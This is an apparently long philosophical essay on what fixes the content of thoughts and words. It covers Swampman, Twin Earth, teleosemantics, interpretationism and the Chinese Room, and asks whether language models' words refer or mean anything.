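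In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys him and, by coincidence, turns the tree into a molecule-for-molecule replica of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends and starts writing articles, and nobody notices. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because he has never met them, and cannot mean anything by "house", because he did not learn the word. If Davidson is right, content depends on the thinker's own past. This verdict is the hardest of the three to accept, because Swampman would answer every question about houses as well as Davidson would have.

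Putnam's conclusion has critics too. The linguist Noam Chomsky pointed out that when someone dips a tea bag into a cup of water, the cup contains tea. But if tea got into the reservoir, people would still call the liquid from their taps "water", even if it were chemically identical to the tea in the cup. He concluded that what counts as water depends on human interests as well as chemistry. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, also argue that externalism suits names and words for natural substances much better than most other words. It is unclear what object the history of "democracy" or "love" would lead back to. These are good reasons not to extend Putnam's conclusion to every word, but if it holds for even one, brain states alone do not always fix content.

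None of the three cases shows that thought is independent of the physical. The two planets differ chemically, the two communities differ in the sounds people make when they talk about sore legs, and Swampman and Davidson have different pasts. As with the banknote, the deciding facts are physical but lie outside the thing itself. So an observer who scanned Ada and her twin would get identical recordings and could not tell from them which liquid each was thinking about.

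### What the duplicates share

Ada and her twin still both go to the tap when they are thirsty, and it seems natural to explain this by something they both think. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor argued that psychology needs a kind of content that duplicates share, which philosophers call narrow content, because only what is in Ada's head can move her arm. Fodor treated narrow content as a rule that gives an ordinary content for each set of surroundings. The rule for "water" gives H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. Others have described narrow content more informally, as something like "the clear drinkable liquid around here".

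Narrow content is well suited to explaining behaviour, but it is strange because, unlike ordinary content, it makes a thought true or false only in combination with some surroundings. Fodor conceded that nobody could strictly say in English what the twins' shared narrow content is, because the English word "water" already refers to H₂O. By 1994 he had decided that narrow content was unnecessary for psychology.

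A successful theory of narrow content would mean that a kind of content supervenes on the brain, but an observer would still have difficulty identifying that content. To discover the rule for Ada's "water", the observer would have to work out how she would apply the word in surroundings she has never been in, and would again face the problem of which rule a finite creature is following.

### What a frog's detector is for

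Externalism identifies where the facts that fix content lie, but it does not yet explain how a physical state can be correct or incorrect, which Kripke required of any theory of meaning. The most developed attempt to explain this in natural terms starts from biological function.

A frog has nerve cells that fire when something small and dark moves across its field of view, and the frog then snaps at it. Usually it is a fly, but sometimes it is a bee. If the firing of these cells meant whatever causes it, it would mean "fly or bee", and the frog would never be wrong. Millière and Buckner use this case to explain why theories of content need more than causes. Boghossian raises the same problem with a man who calls a cow a horse on a dark night.

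A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. Hearts exist today because those of earlier animals pumped blood, and the noise played no part in that. A heart that doesn't pump is therefore malfunctioning. In the same way, frogs have their detector because it helped earlier frogs catch flies. So its function is to detect flies, and when it fires at a bee, it misrepresents the bee as a fly. This kind of theory is called teleosemantics, from the Greek *telos*, meaning purpose.

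On this view, a state can mean something without being reliable. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that prey animals may often react to predators that aren't there. A false alarm wastes a few seconds, while missing a predator can get the animal killed, so selection can favour a detector that is usually wrong. How often a state occurs with a predator present would therefore be a poor guide to its meaning.

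### The hoverfly's rule

Ruth Millikan applied the same idea to Kripke's problem in "Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox" (1990). A male hoverfly hovers in one place and darts off to intercept any female that passes. He does not head straight for her. Biologists found that he turns through an angle that depends on how fast her image crosses his eye:

angle away from the target = 180° - (image speed in degrees per second) ÷ 10

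If a female is flying directly at a male, her image hardly moves sideways, so he turns right round and accelerates in the direction she is going. She catches up with him as he gathers speed. If her image moves at 300 degrees per second, he turns to face 150 degrees away from her. This works because females are all about the same size and fly at about the same speed, so he first sees them at about the same distance.

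The hoverfly conforms to this rule without knowing it, through a mechanism he inherited because conforming to the rule brought his ancestors together with females. A sceptic can invent a rival rule. Suppose none of the hoverfly's ancestors ever saw an image moving at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. Everything they did then also fits the rule "turn as above, but stay still if the speed is between 500 and 510". Millikan replies that the history has to *explain* why the mechanism spread. The ancestors reached females because the angle of their turns matched the speed of the images, and the exception adds nothing to that explanation. So a male who stays still at 505 degrees per second has made a mistake, even if every living male does the same.

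The answer depends on preferring a plain explanation to one with an added exception that explains nothing. That preference seems as fair here as it was for green and grue. Millikan's account also improves on theories based on dispositions, because it does not have to base the standard of correctness on what the hoverfly would do. For example, a male hoverfly that chases a flying pebble turns at the angle the rule requires but still fails to achieve the rule's purpose.

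Learning can select for habits, including ones that nobody evolved to have, such as those used in column addition. Smith, who never carries, went to a school where teachers marked 28 wrong for 19 + 19, while the cipher clerk trained in an office where 28 was right. On a teleosemantic theory, their habits can have different functions even though they write the same figures, and an observer could discover this difference from school and office records.

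### Fly, or small dark thing?

Fodor objected that natural selection cannot determine whether a frog represents its prey as a "fly" or as a "small dark thing". Nearly every small dark moving thing in the frog's pond was a fly, so snapping at one usually meant snapping at the other. Both descriptions seem to explain equally well why the frog's ancestors ate.

Elliott Sober describes a child's toy in which balls of several sizes fall through a series of sieves, and only the smallest reach the bottom. All the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy has selected green balls, but it selected them *for* being small, since a small red ball would have got through and a large green one would not. So two properties can always occur together even though only one of them causes the selection.

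In the frog's case both properties matter, because being small and dark sets off the detector and being nutritious keeps the frog alive. Teleosemanticists disagree about which property matters for content, though neither choice makes the content exactly "fly". Karen Neander chose the first, because a detector's function is to respond to certain things and this one responds to size, darkness and movement. Millikan chose the second, because the tongue and stomach, which use the signal, can do their job only if food is there. If a frog swallows a lead pellet, its detector has misrepresented the pellet on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's.

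This may not be a serious problem for frogs. A frog may have no thought precise enough to translate into a single English word, and both theories still distinguish a working detector from a faulty one. The problem matters more for people, who can think of a fly as a fly and know how it differs from a pellet. It also matters for anyone hoping to work out what a state represents from its history, because two observers could agree about every event in the frog's evolution and still disagree about what its detector represents.

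The other standard objection to teleosemantics is based on Swampman, who has no history. According to the theory, his states have no functions when he first steps out of the swamp, so he has no beliefs. Even his heart does not have the function of pumping. Critics find this absurd, since a doctor could treat him exactly as she would treat Davidson.

Some defenders accept the result for Swampman's first moments, but add that he would soon start to learn, which would give his states functions. David Papineau argued that the theory is about what beliefs actually are, as chemistry is about what water actually is. We can imagine a watery liquid that is not H₂O without refuting chemistry, and Swampman may likewise only resemble a believer. This is a fair defence against an imaginary counterexample, but it persuades only someone who already has grounds to think that function makes a state a belief,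 as being H₂O makes a liquid water. Critics can reply that what makes a state a belief is more plausibly the way it guides action.

### The octopus and the bear

Language models are real systems that in some ways resemble these imaginary cases. A model trained only on text has never seen a fly or drunk water, but it has a long history of exposure to what people wrote about them. Experts disagree about whether that is enough for understanding. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers who answered a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

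Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the best-known argument that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone. They distinguish form, the marks or sounds of a language, from meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what a speaker wants to convey by it. Speakers usually want to convey something about the world outside language. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form has nothing from which to learn that relation.

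Bender and Koller illustrate this with two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. An extremely clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place. It does well at small talk, and when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say similar things. But when a bear attacks A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no idea what to suggest because it does not know what sticks or bears are. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model of the time, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

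This has not held up well as a prediction about behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière remarked in 2023 that language models already gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. They therefore changed the story so that the humans never discover the octopus, and asked whether its messages would mean anything even then. That question is harder, and no test of the octopus's replies can answer it. For Bender and Koller, what matters is whether anything in the octopus's training connected the signals with what A and B wanted to convey.

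### Borrowed names

Externalists can reply that people often refer to things they know almost nothing about. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that Luke, a student, reads a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke then messages a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He has said something false about Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would not have said anything about anyone. Luke differs from the ants because he got the name through a chain of people that leads back to Peano. Saul Kripke explained names this way in the 1970s.

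A language model trained on the same sentence gets the name from the same chain. The text is more than a string of shapes because it has a history, whether or not the model has access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. They do not claim to have shown that the words do refer.

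Kripke also required a speaker to intend to use the name for the same person that her source did, and it is not obvious that a language model intends anything. Millière and Buckner describe two responses to this problem. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because its developers built it to keep using words as its training texts do. Jessica Pepp argues that no intention is necessary, since small children pass names on simply by repeating them.

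*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, a reply to Koch, argues that training breaks the chain. On this view, a model uses texts only as data about which words follow which, as someone might use a shelf of philosophy books to count how often "and" occurs. It makes no difference to the count that Kant meant something. The essay argues that meaning comes from the designers' purpose. When a bank's computer sends an email to "Samuel", the name refers to a particular customer, though no employee had him in mind, because people set up the system to do this. Similarly, on this view, ChatGPT's names refer because developers designed it to produce true answers. The essay's case against Koch relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak evidence. The comparison with counting is also doubtful, because a model's use of "Peano" depends on how people have used the name, whereas a count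 of "and" keeps nothing of what Kant wrote.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use this kind of dependence to test whether copied or generated text has meaning. If a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. If a machine copies single words at random from a library, each word also keeps its meaning, but if the machine happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sequence is an accident and has no meaning as a sentence. By contrast, a machine that takes a real sentence and swaps one name for another can produce a meaningful sentence. "Barack Obama was born in 1564" is false, so it must mean something, and it does because the machine reliably preserves the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald argue that language models inherit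 meaning in a similar way, since they produce intelligible text after training on intelligible text and would surely produce gibberish after training on gibberish.

Lederman and Mahowald also found a case that inherited reference does not cover. They asked ChatGPT to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described a "Marion Starlight" who helped to lead the French Revolution, sat on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever used it for him, so the model cannot have inherited the reference. Perhaps the user's intention supplies it, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that the model could have received the same prompt by chance from a random source, and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. They take such cases as some evidence that the model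 itself has intentions. Pepp instead suggests a more basic capacity to have a particular thing in mind.

Baggio and Murphy object that only people refer to things, which they do by using words, and that the words themselves do not refer. They add that a model could not use "here" or "us" as a speaker does, since it has no location and belongs to no group. But they want to be able to call a machine-written biography of Peano false, and they recognise that this is difficult if "Peano" in it refers to nobody.

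### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, question whether meaning needs reference. "Justice" has no obvious object, and "perpetual motion machine" cannot have one, yet both are meaningful. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be a pheromone that intelligent ants put on their letters. It is a stamp because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. On this view, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its role, which is how it connects with other concepts, as "stamp" connects with payment and delivery.

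People's concepts shaped the texts they wrote, so a model could learn many of these connections from text. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that some models have done so. In one case, a text-trained model's internal states for colour words were related to one another in the same way as the colours themselves, with red closer to orange than to green. They also hold that an investigator can tell what a system means only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, not from its training data or design.

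However, the same pattern of relations can fit more than one subject matter. Suppose that engineers on Earth and Twin Earth each train a model on everything that people had written by 1750. The texts are identical, so the same training procedure, with the same random starting weights, produces identical models. Every concept has the same role in both models, but if their words refer at all, "water" presumably refers to a different liquid in each. Piantadosi and Hill can partly accept this, because they treat reference as one aspect of meaning that only some concepts have. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further, arguing that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally coherent, so something besides coherence has to connect one of them with the actual world.

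Millière and Buckner raise other difficulties. If a concept's meaning depends on all its connections, learning one new fact about stamps might change the meaning of every word a person knows. Piantadosi and Hill also draw on Ned Block's version of the theory, which included connections with perception and action. A text-only model does not have those connections in any straightforward sense.

### Training that rewards truth

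To test whether adding pictures would solve this problem, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a network that learns from millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would connect "dog" with images of dogs and the sound of barking. But the images and sounds are also just patterns in its data, so we would still need to explain what makes any of its states about dogs.

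Like teleosemantics, Coelho Mollo and Millière look to causes and selection to decide whether a language model's internal states represent the world. The causes are indirect, since the world affects people, people write, and the model learns from what they write. Most people's thoughts about enriched uranium have a similar source. Selection happens in training. Learning to predict the next word gives the model's states a function only within language. But people later rank the model's answers, partly by whether they are true. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score well on those predictions. This rewards states that help to produce answers matching the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the function of representing the world accurately, so it misrepresents the world when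 it states a falsehood.

This would explain how a text-only model could have states about the world when the network trained on recordings might not. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without the later training also write meaningful text, and would probably do about as well with "Marion Starlight". This is a reason to doubt that meaningful text requires the later training, but a less clear reason to doubt that the training helps give content to a model's internal states.

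The frog example raises a further problem. The people who rank a model's answers can judge them only by what they believe or can look up. In training, true answers and answers that seem true to a careful reader mostly coincide, as flies and small dark things did in the frog's pond. So one could say either that the model's states have the function of tracking the facts, or that they only have the function of tracking what raters approve. If a confident falsehood fooled every rater, it would be a malfunction on the first description and a success on the second. Coelho Mollo and Millière can point to the instructions, which called for truth, but those instructions are in the developers' documents, not in the network.

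### A model with no history

*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* briefly mentions a chatbot counterpart of Swampman. Suppose a fault in a data centre fills a disk with random numbers that happen to match the weights of a working chatbot. The copy would behave exactly as the chatbot does. Whether its words meant anything at the moment of its creation would depend on which theory of meaning is right, and an observer would need to look for different evidence under each theory.

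| Proposed by | What an observer would have to check | Do the accidental copy's words mean anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | Whether training linked words with what speakers wanted to convey | No, and nor do those of a text-only original |
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Whether the model belongs to a community whose words trace back to things | Not unless it can join one |
| Koch | Whether designers built it to continue the use of words in its texts | No |
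| Lederman and Mahowald, on inherited meaning | Whether its output depends on intelligible human writing | No |
| Piantadosi and Hill | How its internal states relate to one another | Yes |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Whether training selected its states for matching the world | No |

Only Piantadosi and Hill look for their evidence inside the network, and even they need more than its activations at one moment, because a concept's role includes the connections it would make in other conversations. On the other views, an engineer with a perfect recording of both machines would also need to know where the weights came from. She could still find the internal state that led either machine to write a plural verb after a singular noun. But Millière and Buckner point out that she would need a theory of what gives that state the function of representing the noun before she could count it as misrepresenting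 the noun.

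## Ascribing thoughts by making sense of the whole person

An observer can often learn what a stranger means by watching how she uses her words, even without knowing their history. W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson, the inventor of Swampman, thought philosophers could learn what meaning is by studying how an observer would do this from scratch. On the view that grew out of their work, often called interpretationism, the observer has to assign a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together, so that most of what she says and does makes sense. The person's thoughts, on this view, are the ones the best assignment gives her.

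### Quine's translator

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a translator working with a speaker of a language that no outsider had learned. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator guesses this means "rabbit". Once she has worked out his words for "yes" and "no", she can test her guess by pointing at things and asking "Gavagai?" He says yes to a rabbit of another colour and no to an owl.

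The same answers fit a rival translation, "undetached rabbit part", since nobody sees a rabbit without seeing part of one. The translator might point to the rabbit's ear, then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A yes seems to favour whole rabbits. But Quine replied that the expression she translates as "is the same as" may mean "is part of the same rabbit as", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains.

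Quine concluded that there is no fact about what "gavagai" refers to. He held that the physical facts settle everything there is to settle, and that the only physical facts relevant to translation are a speaker's dispositions to agree or disagree with sentences. Those dispositions fit both translations. In practice the translator would write "rabbit" because it makes conversation easier, but Quine did not think this made it the true translation.

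Noam Chomsky objected that evidence never completely settles a theory in physics either, and nobody infers that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine answered that even after we adopt a theory of nature and treat it as settling all the facts, rival translations still fit. His answer relies on his claim about which physical facts matter. Someone who thinks that meaning also depends on the mechanism in the speaker's head, or on how he learned the word, will say that Quine left out the facts that determine which translation is correct.

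### One remark and an umbrella

Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a speaker's meanings and beliefs at the same time. Suppose she notices that a German speaker accepts "Es regnet" as true when it is raining nearby. What he accepts depends both on what the sentence means and on what he believes about the weather, so she can't work out either from this observation alone. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker is mostly reasonable and sees the world much as she does. If it is plainly raining, he probably believes that it is, so "Es regnet" probably means that it is raining. She then checks this interpretation against his other uses of the words.

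Desire is a third unknown. Suppose Ada looks out of the window, says "It is raining" and leaves without her umbrella. Many explanations fit, but they lead us to expect different behaviour from her later.

| What Ada may think and want | What else we would expect |
|---|---|
| It is raining, and she enjoys walking in the rain | She leaves her hood down and takes the long way |
| It is raining, but she would rather get wet than carry an umbrella | She shares a friend's umbrella if the friend holds it |
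| It is raining and she wants to stay dry, but she thinks her umbrella is at work | She takes it when someone points to it in the hall |
| It is dry, but she wants her brother to stay indoors | She hangs the washing outside when he is not looking |
| It is misty, and she uses "raining" for mist | She says "It is raining" in any fog |
| It is raining and she wants to stay dry, but she forgot | She comes back for the umbrella, annoyed |

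We cannot work out both what a person believes and what she wants from one action. Let *p* be how likely Ada thinks she is to get wet without the umbrella, *d* how much she would mind getting wet, and *c* the nuisance of carrying the umbrella. If she is rational and the umbrella works, she takes it when *p* × *d* is greater than *c*. Suppose *c* is 2. If she is 90% sure of getting wet but hardly minds (*d* = 1), *p* × *d* is 0.9. If she thinks the chance is only 10% but would mind a great deal (*d* = 10), it is 1. Both values are less than 2, so she leaves the umbrella behind in either case.

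The philosopher Frank Ramsey found a way round this in the 1920s. Suppose Ada prefers £5 to £1, but does not care whether she gets £5 for heads and £1 for tails or the other way round. Then she must think heads and tails equally likely, whatever the money is worth to her. An experimenter can use bets on the coin to measure how much she wants other things, and then use those measurements to find out how likely she thinks it is to rain. Davidson knew such problems from conducting experiments on decision-making with Patrick Suppes, as Suppes recalls in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*.

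Ramsey's method works only if Ada understands the bets, has no objection to gambling and chooses consistently. These are further assumptions about her mind, and Davidson thought that nobody could ever get rid of them all. Suppose we define believing that there is life on Mars, without mentioning the mind, as answering "Yes" to "Is there life on Mars?" The answer shows this belief only if the person understands English and means to answer the question. Each time we repair the definition, we add another condition about what the person thinks or wants.

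### Why no strict law connects brain and belief

In "The Material Mind" (1973), Davidson imagined that engineers had built an artificial man who behaved like anyone else, and that they knew the physics of every part of him well enough to predict each movement of his lips. He argued that they would still have to work out what the man meant by interpreting him, as they would with a stranger. Their knowledge would save them some time, because they could calculate what he would do in new circumstances instead of waiting to see. But a complete list of his dispositions would not be a list of his beliefs, just as a complete record of what Ada does with umbrellas is not yet an account of what she thinks about rain.

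Davidson had already explained in *Mental Events* why he expected no strict laws to bridge this gap. He began with a rule about length: if one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, then the first is longer than the third. If our measurements broke this rule, we would suspect the test, or suspect that the rods had bent. If things broke it everywhere, we could not make sense of their having lengths at all. He thought rationality plays a similar part for belief. We can ascribe a belief to someone only as part of a largely coherent pattern of beliefs, desires and intentions, whereas physical descriptions of a brain don't have to meet this requirement.

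Suppose neuroscientists propose a law that people are in brain state B when, and only when, they believe it is raining. One day Ada is in state B, but she is watering the garden, has just hung out the washing, and bets her brother £10 that the day is dry. An interpreter would conclude that she does not believe it is raining, and that the law has an exception. Davidson thinks anyone who ascribes beliefs has to be ready to make this kind of adjustment, which a strict law would rule out.

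This leaves room for rough correlations. If people in state B have usually believed that it was raining, that is a good reason to expect the next person in state B to believe it too. Davidson also held that every mental event that causes or results from a physical event is itself a physical event, and that the mental supervenes on the physical. He called his position anomalous monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of that name summarises it as the view that psychology is not reducible to physics even though the two describe the same physical events. Davidson wrote that someone could know the whole physical history of the world and still be unable to predict or explain a single mental event described in mental terms.

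Davidson admitted that his arguments against strict laws did not amount to a proof. A critic could reply that the washing and the bet show only that state B was a poor candidate, and that a law based on a larger state, covering more of Ada's brain and her dispositions, might have no exceptions. Davidson granted that some long physical description might happen to pick out all and only the people who believe it is raining, but he denied that we could ever have reason to trust it as more than roughly true. His argument is convincing when the proposed law mentions one brain state, but less convincing when it mentions every physical fact about a person, because those facts already include the washing and the bet.

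### Karl and the physical facts

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, began with every physical fact about a man called Karl. They include the mass and charge of each particle in him, his whole physical past, and how his parts would respond in other circumstances. Lewis asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. He was not asking how anyone would find out, though he found it helpful to imagine a being who knew all the physical facts and had to work out the rest. He suggested six principles to guide it:

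1. Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place, given his life so far.
2. His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does.
3. He and his companions try to say "It is raining" only when it is, and expect the same of one another.
4. The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite set of rules, preferably simple ones.
5. He is normally disposed to say what he believes.
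6. His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis thought these principles were common sense, and that they implicitly define belief, desire and meaning. The being would therefore need them as well as the physics, so on Lewis's view it would not read thoughts off directly. But it would need no facts about Karl's mind in particular, and in that respect Lewis was more optimistic than Davidson about what physical knowledge makes possible. Lewis also thought Davidson's method relied too heavily on speech. He preferred to use everything Karl does, with or without words, to find his beliefs and desires, and only then to work out his language.

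They also disagreed about whether two interpretations could be equally good. Davidson considered a woman who calls emeralds "blue". We can say that she believes emeralds are green and uses "blue" to mean green, or that she uses "blue" as we do and wrongly believes that emeralds are blue. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson thought that no fact makes one of these interpretations right and the other wrong, and that choosing between them is like choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. He seems too pessimistic about this example. If the woman uses "blue" to mean green, she will call grass "blue" too. If she is wrong about emeralds, perhaps because she has only seen them under a coloured lamp, she will expect an emerald to match the sky.

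Lewis accepted that the physical facts might leave some things open, such as how a sentence divides into meaningful parts, or what a compulsive thief with confused desires wants. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could satisfy every principle perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show only that we had not yet found all the principles. He called this his credo, and it protects his position from any counterexample of this kind.

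Nine years later, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) changed his account to say that we should interpret Karl by the scheme that works best for his kind, even if another scheme would suit Karl better. He gave the example of a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. Suppose one calculator is made with a defect, so that the state lacks its usual effects. We still say that this calculator has the number in register 17 when it is in that state, because that is what the state is in calculators of its model.

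This gives Lewis a way to recognise a fault, as Kripke's sceptic demanded. If Smith never carries, her states can still be thoughts about addition, because in most people such states lead to carrying. But someone has to decide which kind of person she is, because not carrying is a mistake if she is classed with schoolchildren but not if she is classed with cipher clerks. Lewis acknowledged that sometimes nothing settles a person's kind, and that the person's thoughts are then indeterminate to that extent.

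### Sentences in the brain

Some philosophers hold that to believe something is to have a sentence stored in the brain in the right way. *Beliefs as Mental Sentences* explains that they offer this as the best hypothesis about what beliefs are, not as part of what people ordinarily mean by the word "belief". If they are right, a neuroscientist who learned how the brain encodes these sentences might be able to read Ada's beliefs without interpreting her as a whole person.

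Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, tested the idea with an imaginary operation. A surgeon who knows the code writes "I have an older brother living in Cleveland" into the brain of Tom, an only child. Later, a friend in a bar asks Tom whether he has any siblings, and Tom says he has an older brother in Cleveland. When the friend asks for the brother's name, Tom might be startled by what he has just said and take it back. Or he might stand by it, but know nothing else about this brother and still say that he is an only child. Dennett thought that the surgeon would have failed to give Tom a new belief in either case.

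The surgeon might succeed if she also added a name for the brother, some childhood memories and a habit of sending birthday cards, and deleted whatever made Tom think he was an only child. So the example shows that an inscription counts as the belief that Tom has a brother only if it affects his other thoughts and actions in suitable ways. It does not show that there is no code. In Big Think's *Daniel Dennett*, a later talk on the same theme, Dennett argued that each belief belongs to a larger system of ideas, and that the brain could not store beliefs like a library of sentences.

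The number of beliefs is another difficulty for the library. Ada believes that 17 + 25 is less than a thousand, less than a thousand and one, and so on, and she cannot have a separate inscription for each. A defender of the code can say that the brain stores a few sentences and works out the others when it needs them. This is plausible and would suit Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account of inference, which requires states with a sentence-like structure. But the scientist would then have to know both what the stored sentences are and how the brain uses them. She would also have needed to interpret people in the usual way to decipher the code. After that, she might sometimes use it to correct her interpretations, for instance by discovering that someone was lying about the rain.

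### Finding bad reasoning

An interpreter who assumes that people are rational may seem bound to find that they are. When a man commits the wet-streets fallacy, for example, the interpreter could make his inference valid by taking his word "if" to mean "if and only if".

She can test this translation by asking him whether a street-cleaning lorry could have wet the streets on a dry night. If he says yes and takes back his conclusion, he uses "if" as we do and made a mistake. If he says no, he may have reasoned validly from a false belief about what makes streets wet. Either way, she has to rely on him to get much else right, such as understanding the question, knowing what streets are, and seeing that his answer matters to what he said before.

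Davidson answered the difficulty by arguing that we can recognise an error only against a background of true belief and sensible thought, since "too much confusion leaves nothing to be confused about". If the man called lorries "streets", said yes and no at random, and never changed his mind for a reason, we would have no grounds for saying that he had committed a fallacy about rain, because we could not tell that he was thinking about rain. Charity therefore applies to the person as a whole and permits many local mistakes. Lewis's version even requires us to ascribe some mistakes to Karl if his teachers and experience have misled him, namely those we would have made in his position.

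The interpreter still has to supply the standard. Davidson wrote that she looks for consistency and truth "by our own lights", and Lewis asked what better lights there could be. But if she commits the wet-streets fallacy herself, she will not notice the error in the man's argument, and she may interpret him without difficulty. Frege's case against psychologism implies that their agreement would not make the argument valid.

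### Block's table of conversations

If interpretation looks only at what someone says and does, a machine might pass for a thinker without thinking. Ned Block described one in 1981. Suppose that a test of conversation lasts an hour, and programmers list every sensible conversation that could be typed in that time. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It handles conversation the way Ben handles 17 + 25. Its replies would be as sensible as the programmers could make them, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a jukebox.

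Nobody could build Block's machine. If each word in a conversation could sensibly be followed by any of 20 others, there would be 20¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰¹, conversations of a thousand words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block did not need the machine to be practicable. He was attacking the claim that intelligence is just the capacity to converse sensibly, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

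But the size of the list matters if we treat conversation as evidence of intelligence. No physical system could hold the list, so anything that does converse sensibly for an hour on every subject must work in some other way. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that language models are not machines of Block's kind, because they can memorise only some of the text they learn from and they produce sentences that were not in it. The models may still rely on shallower patterns than a person would, and conversation alone can fail to reveal this.

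An interpretationist can also accept Block's verdict by considering more than the replies. In his postscript, Lewis proposed that a scheme of interpretation should identify attitudes with physical states, at least in part. When Ada believes that it is raining, one state helps to explain why she takes an umbrella, expects wet streets and brings in the washing. Block's machine has no such state. If an engineer changed the line in which it recommends an umbrella, its replies about streets and washing would stay the same. This defence works, but an interpretationist who uses it has to give up the idea that only behaviour counts.

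### Searle's Chinese Room

John Searle's best-known argument also applies to machines with a more complicated inner structure. He first published it in 1980 and presented it for general readers in *Minds Brains and Science* (Searle 1986). In it, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. When people outside pass in strings of symbols, he looks up their shapes, follows the rules and passes other strings out. He doesn't know that the strings he receives are questions and that his replies are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man understands no Chinese, although he does everything that a computer following the same rules would do. He concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, because a program deals only with the shapes of symbols, not their meanings.

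Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the baskets, and that the whole system understands Chinese. A single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain does not understand Chinese either. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand a word of Chinese.

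Our interpreter would find that this man's Chinese answers fit together with one another but not with anything else he does. Asked in Chinese whether he should take an umbrella, he writes in Chinese that he should, because it is raining. Then he walks out without one, since he has no idea what he wrote. Searle can take this mismatch as confirmation that the man does not understand Chinese. Searle's critics can take it as a sign that one body now contains two systems, which need separate interpretations, and that Searle has asked the wrong one whether it understands. We can't settle the dispute by asking the man, because both sides expect him to say that he understands no Chinese.

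Other critics suggest putting the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that it says "It is raining" when it sees rain and then fetches an umbrella. Searle replied that the man in the room would merely receive more symbols, some of them from a camera. But this reply leaves out the symbols' new connection with rain, which externalists consider important. The robot therefore seems better placed than the original room to mean something by "rain", even if a causal connection is not sufficient for meaning. Searle also denied that a program would understand Chinese if it copied the workings of a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. He thought that brains produce understanding through their particular biological powers, as stomachs digest food, and that simulating those powers is not the same as having them. He did not say which powers these are, so it is difficult to check whether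 a machine has them.

### Judging chatbots by what they say

In a 2025 book, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ChatGPT has thoughts. They call this the Whole Hog Thesis, and *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes them as saying that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent". According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever's argument starts from the everyday practice of recognising when someone has answered a question. We do this reliably with people, and when we do it with ChatGPT, we naturally and literally say that it answers us. Cappelen and Dever think this gives us a strong initial reason to believe that it does. But answering makes sense as an action only if the one answering has suitable beliefs and intentions, and these bring further beliefs and desires with them. So our reason for saying that ChatGPT answers questions is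 also a reason to ascribe a whole network of mental states to it, without first looking inside it.

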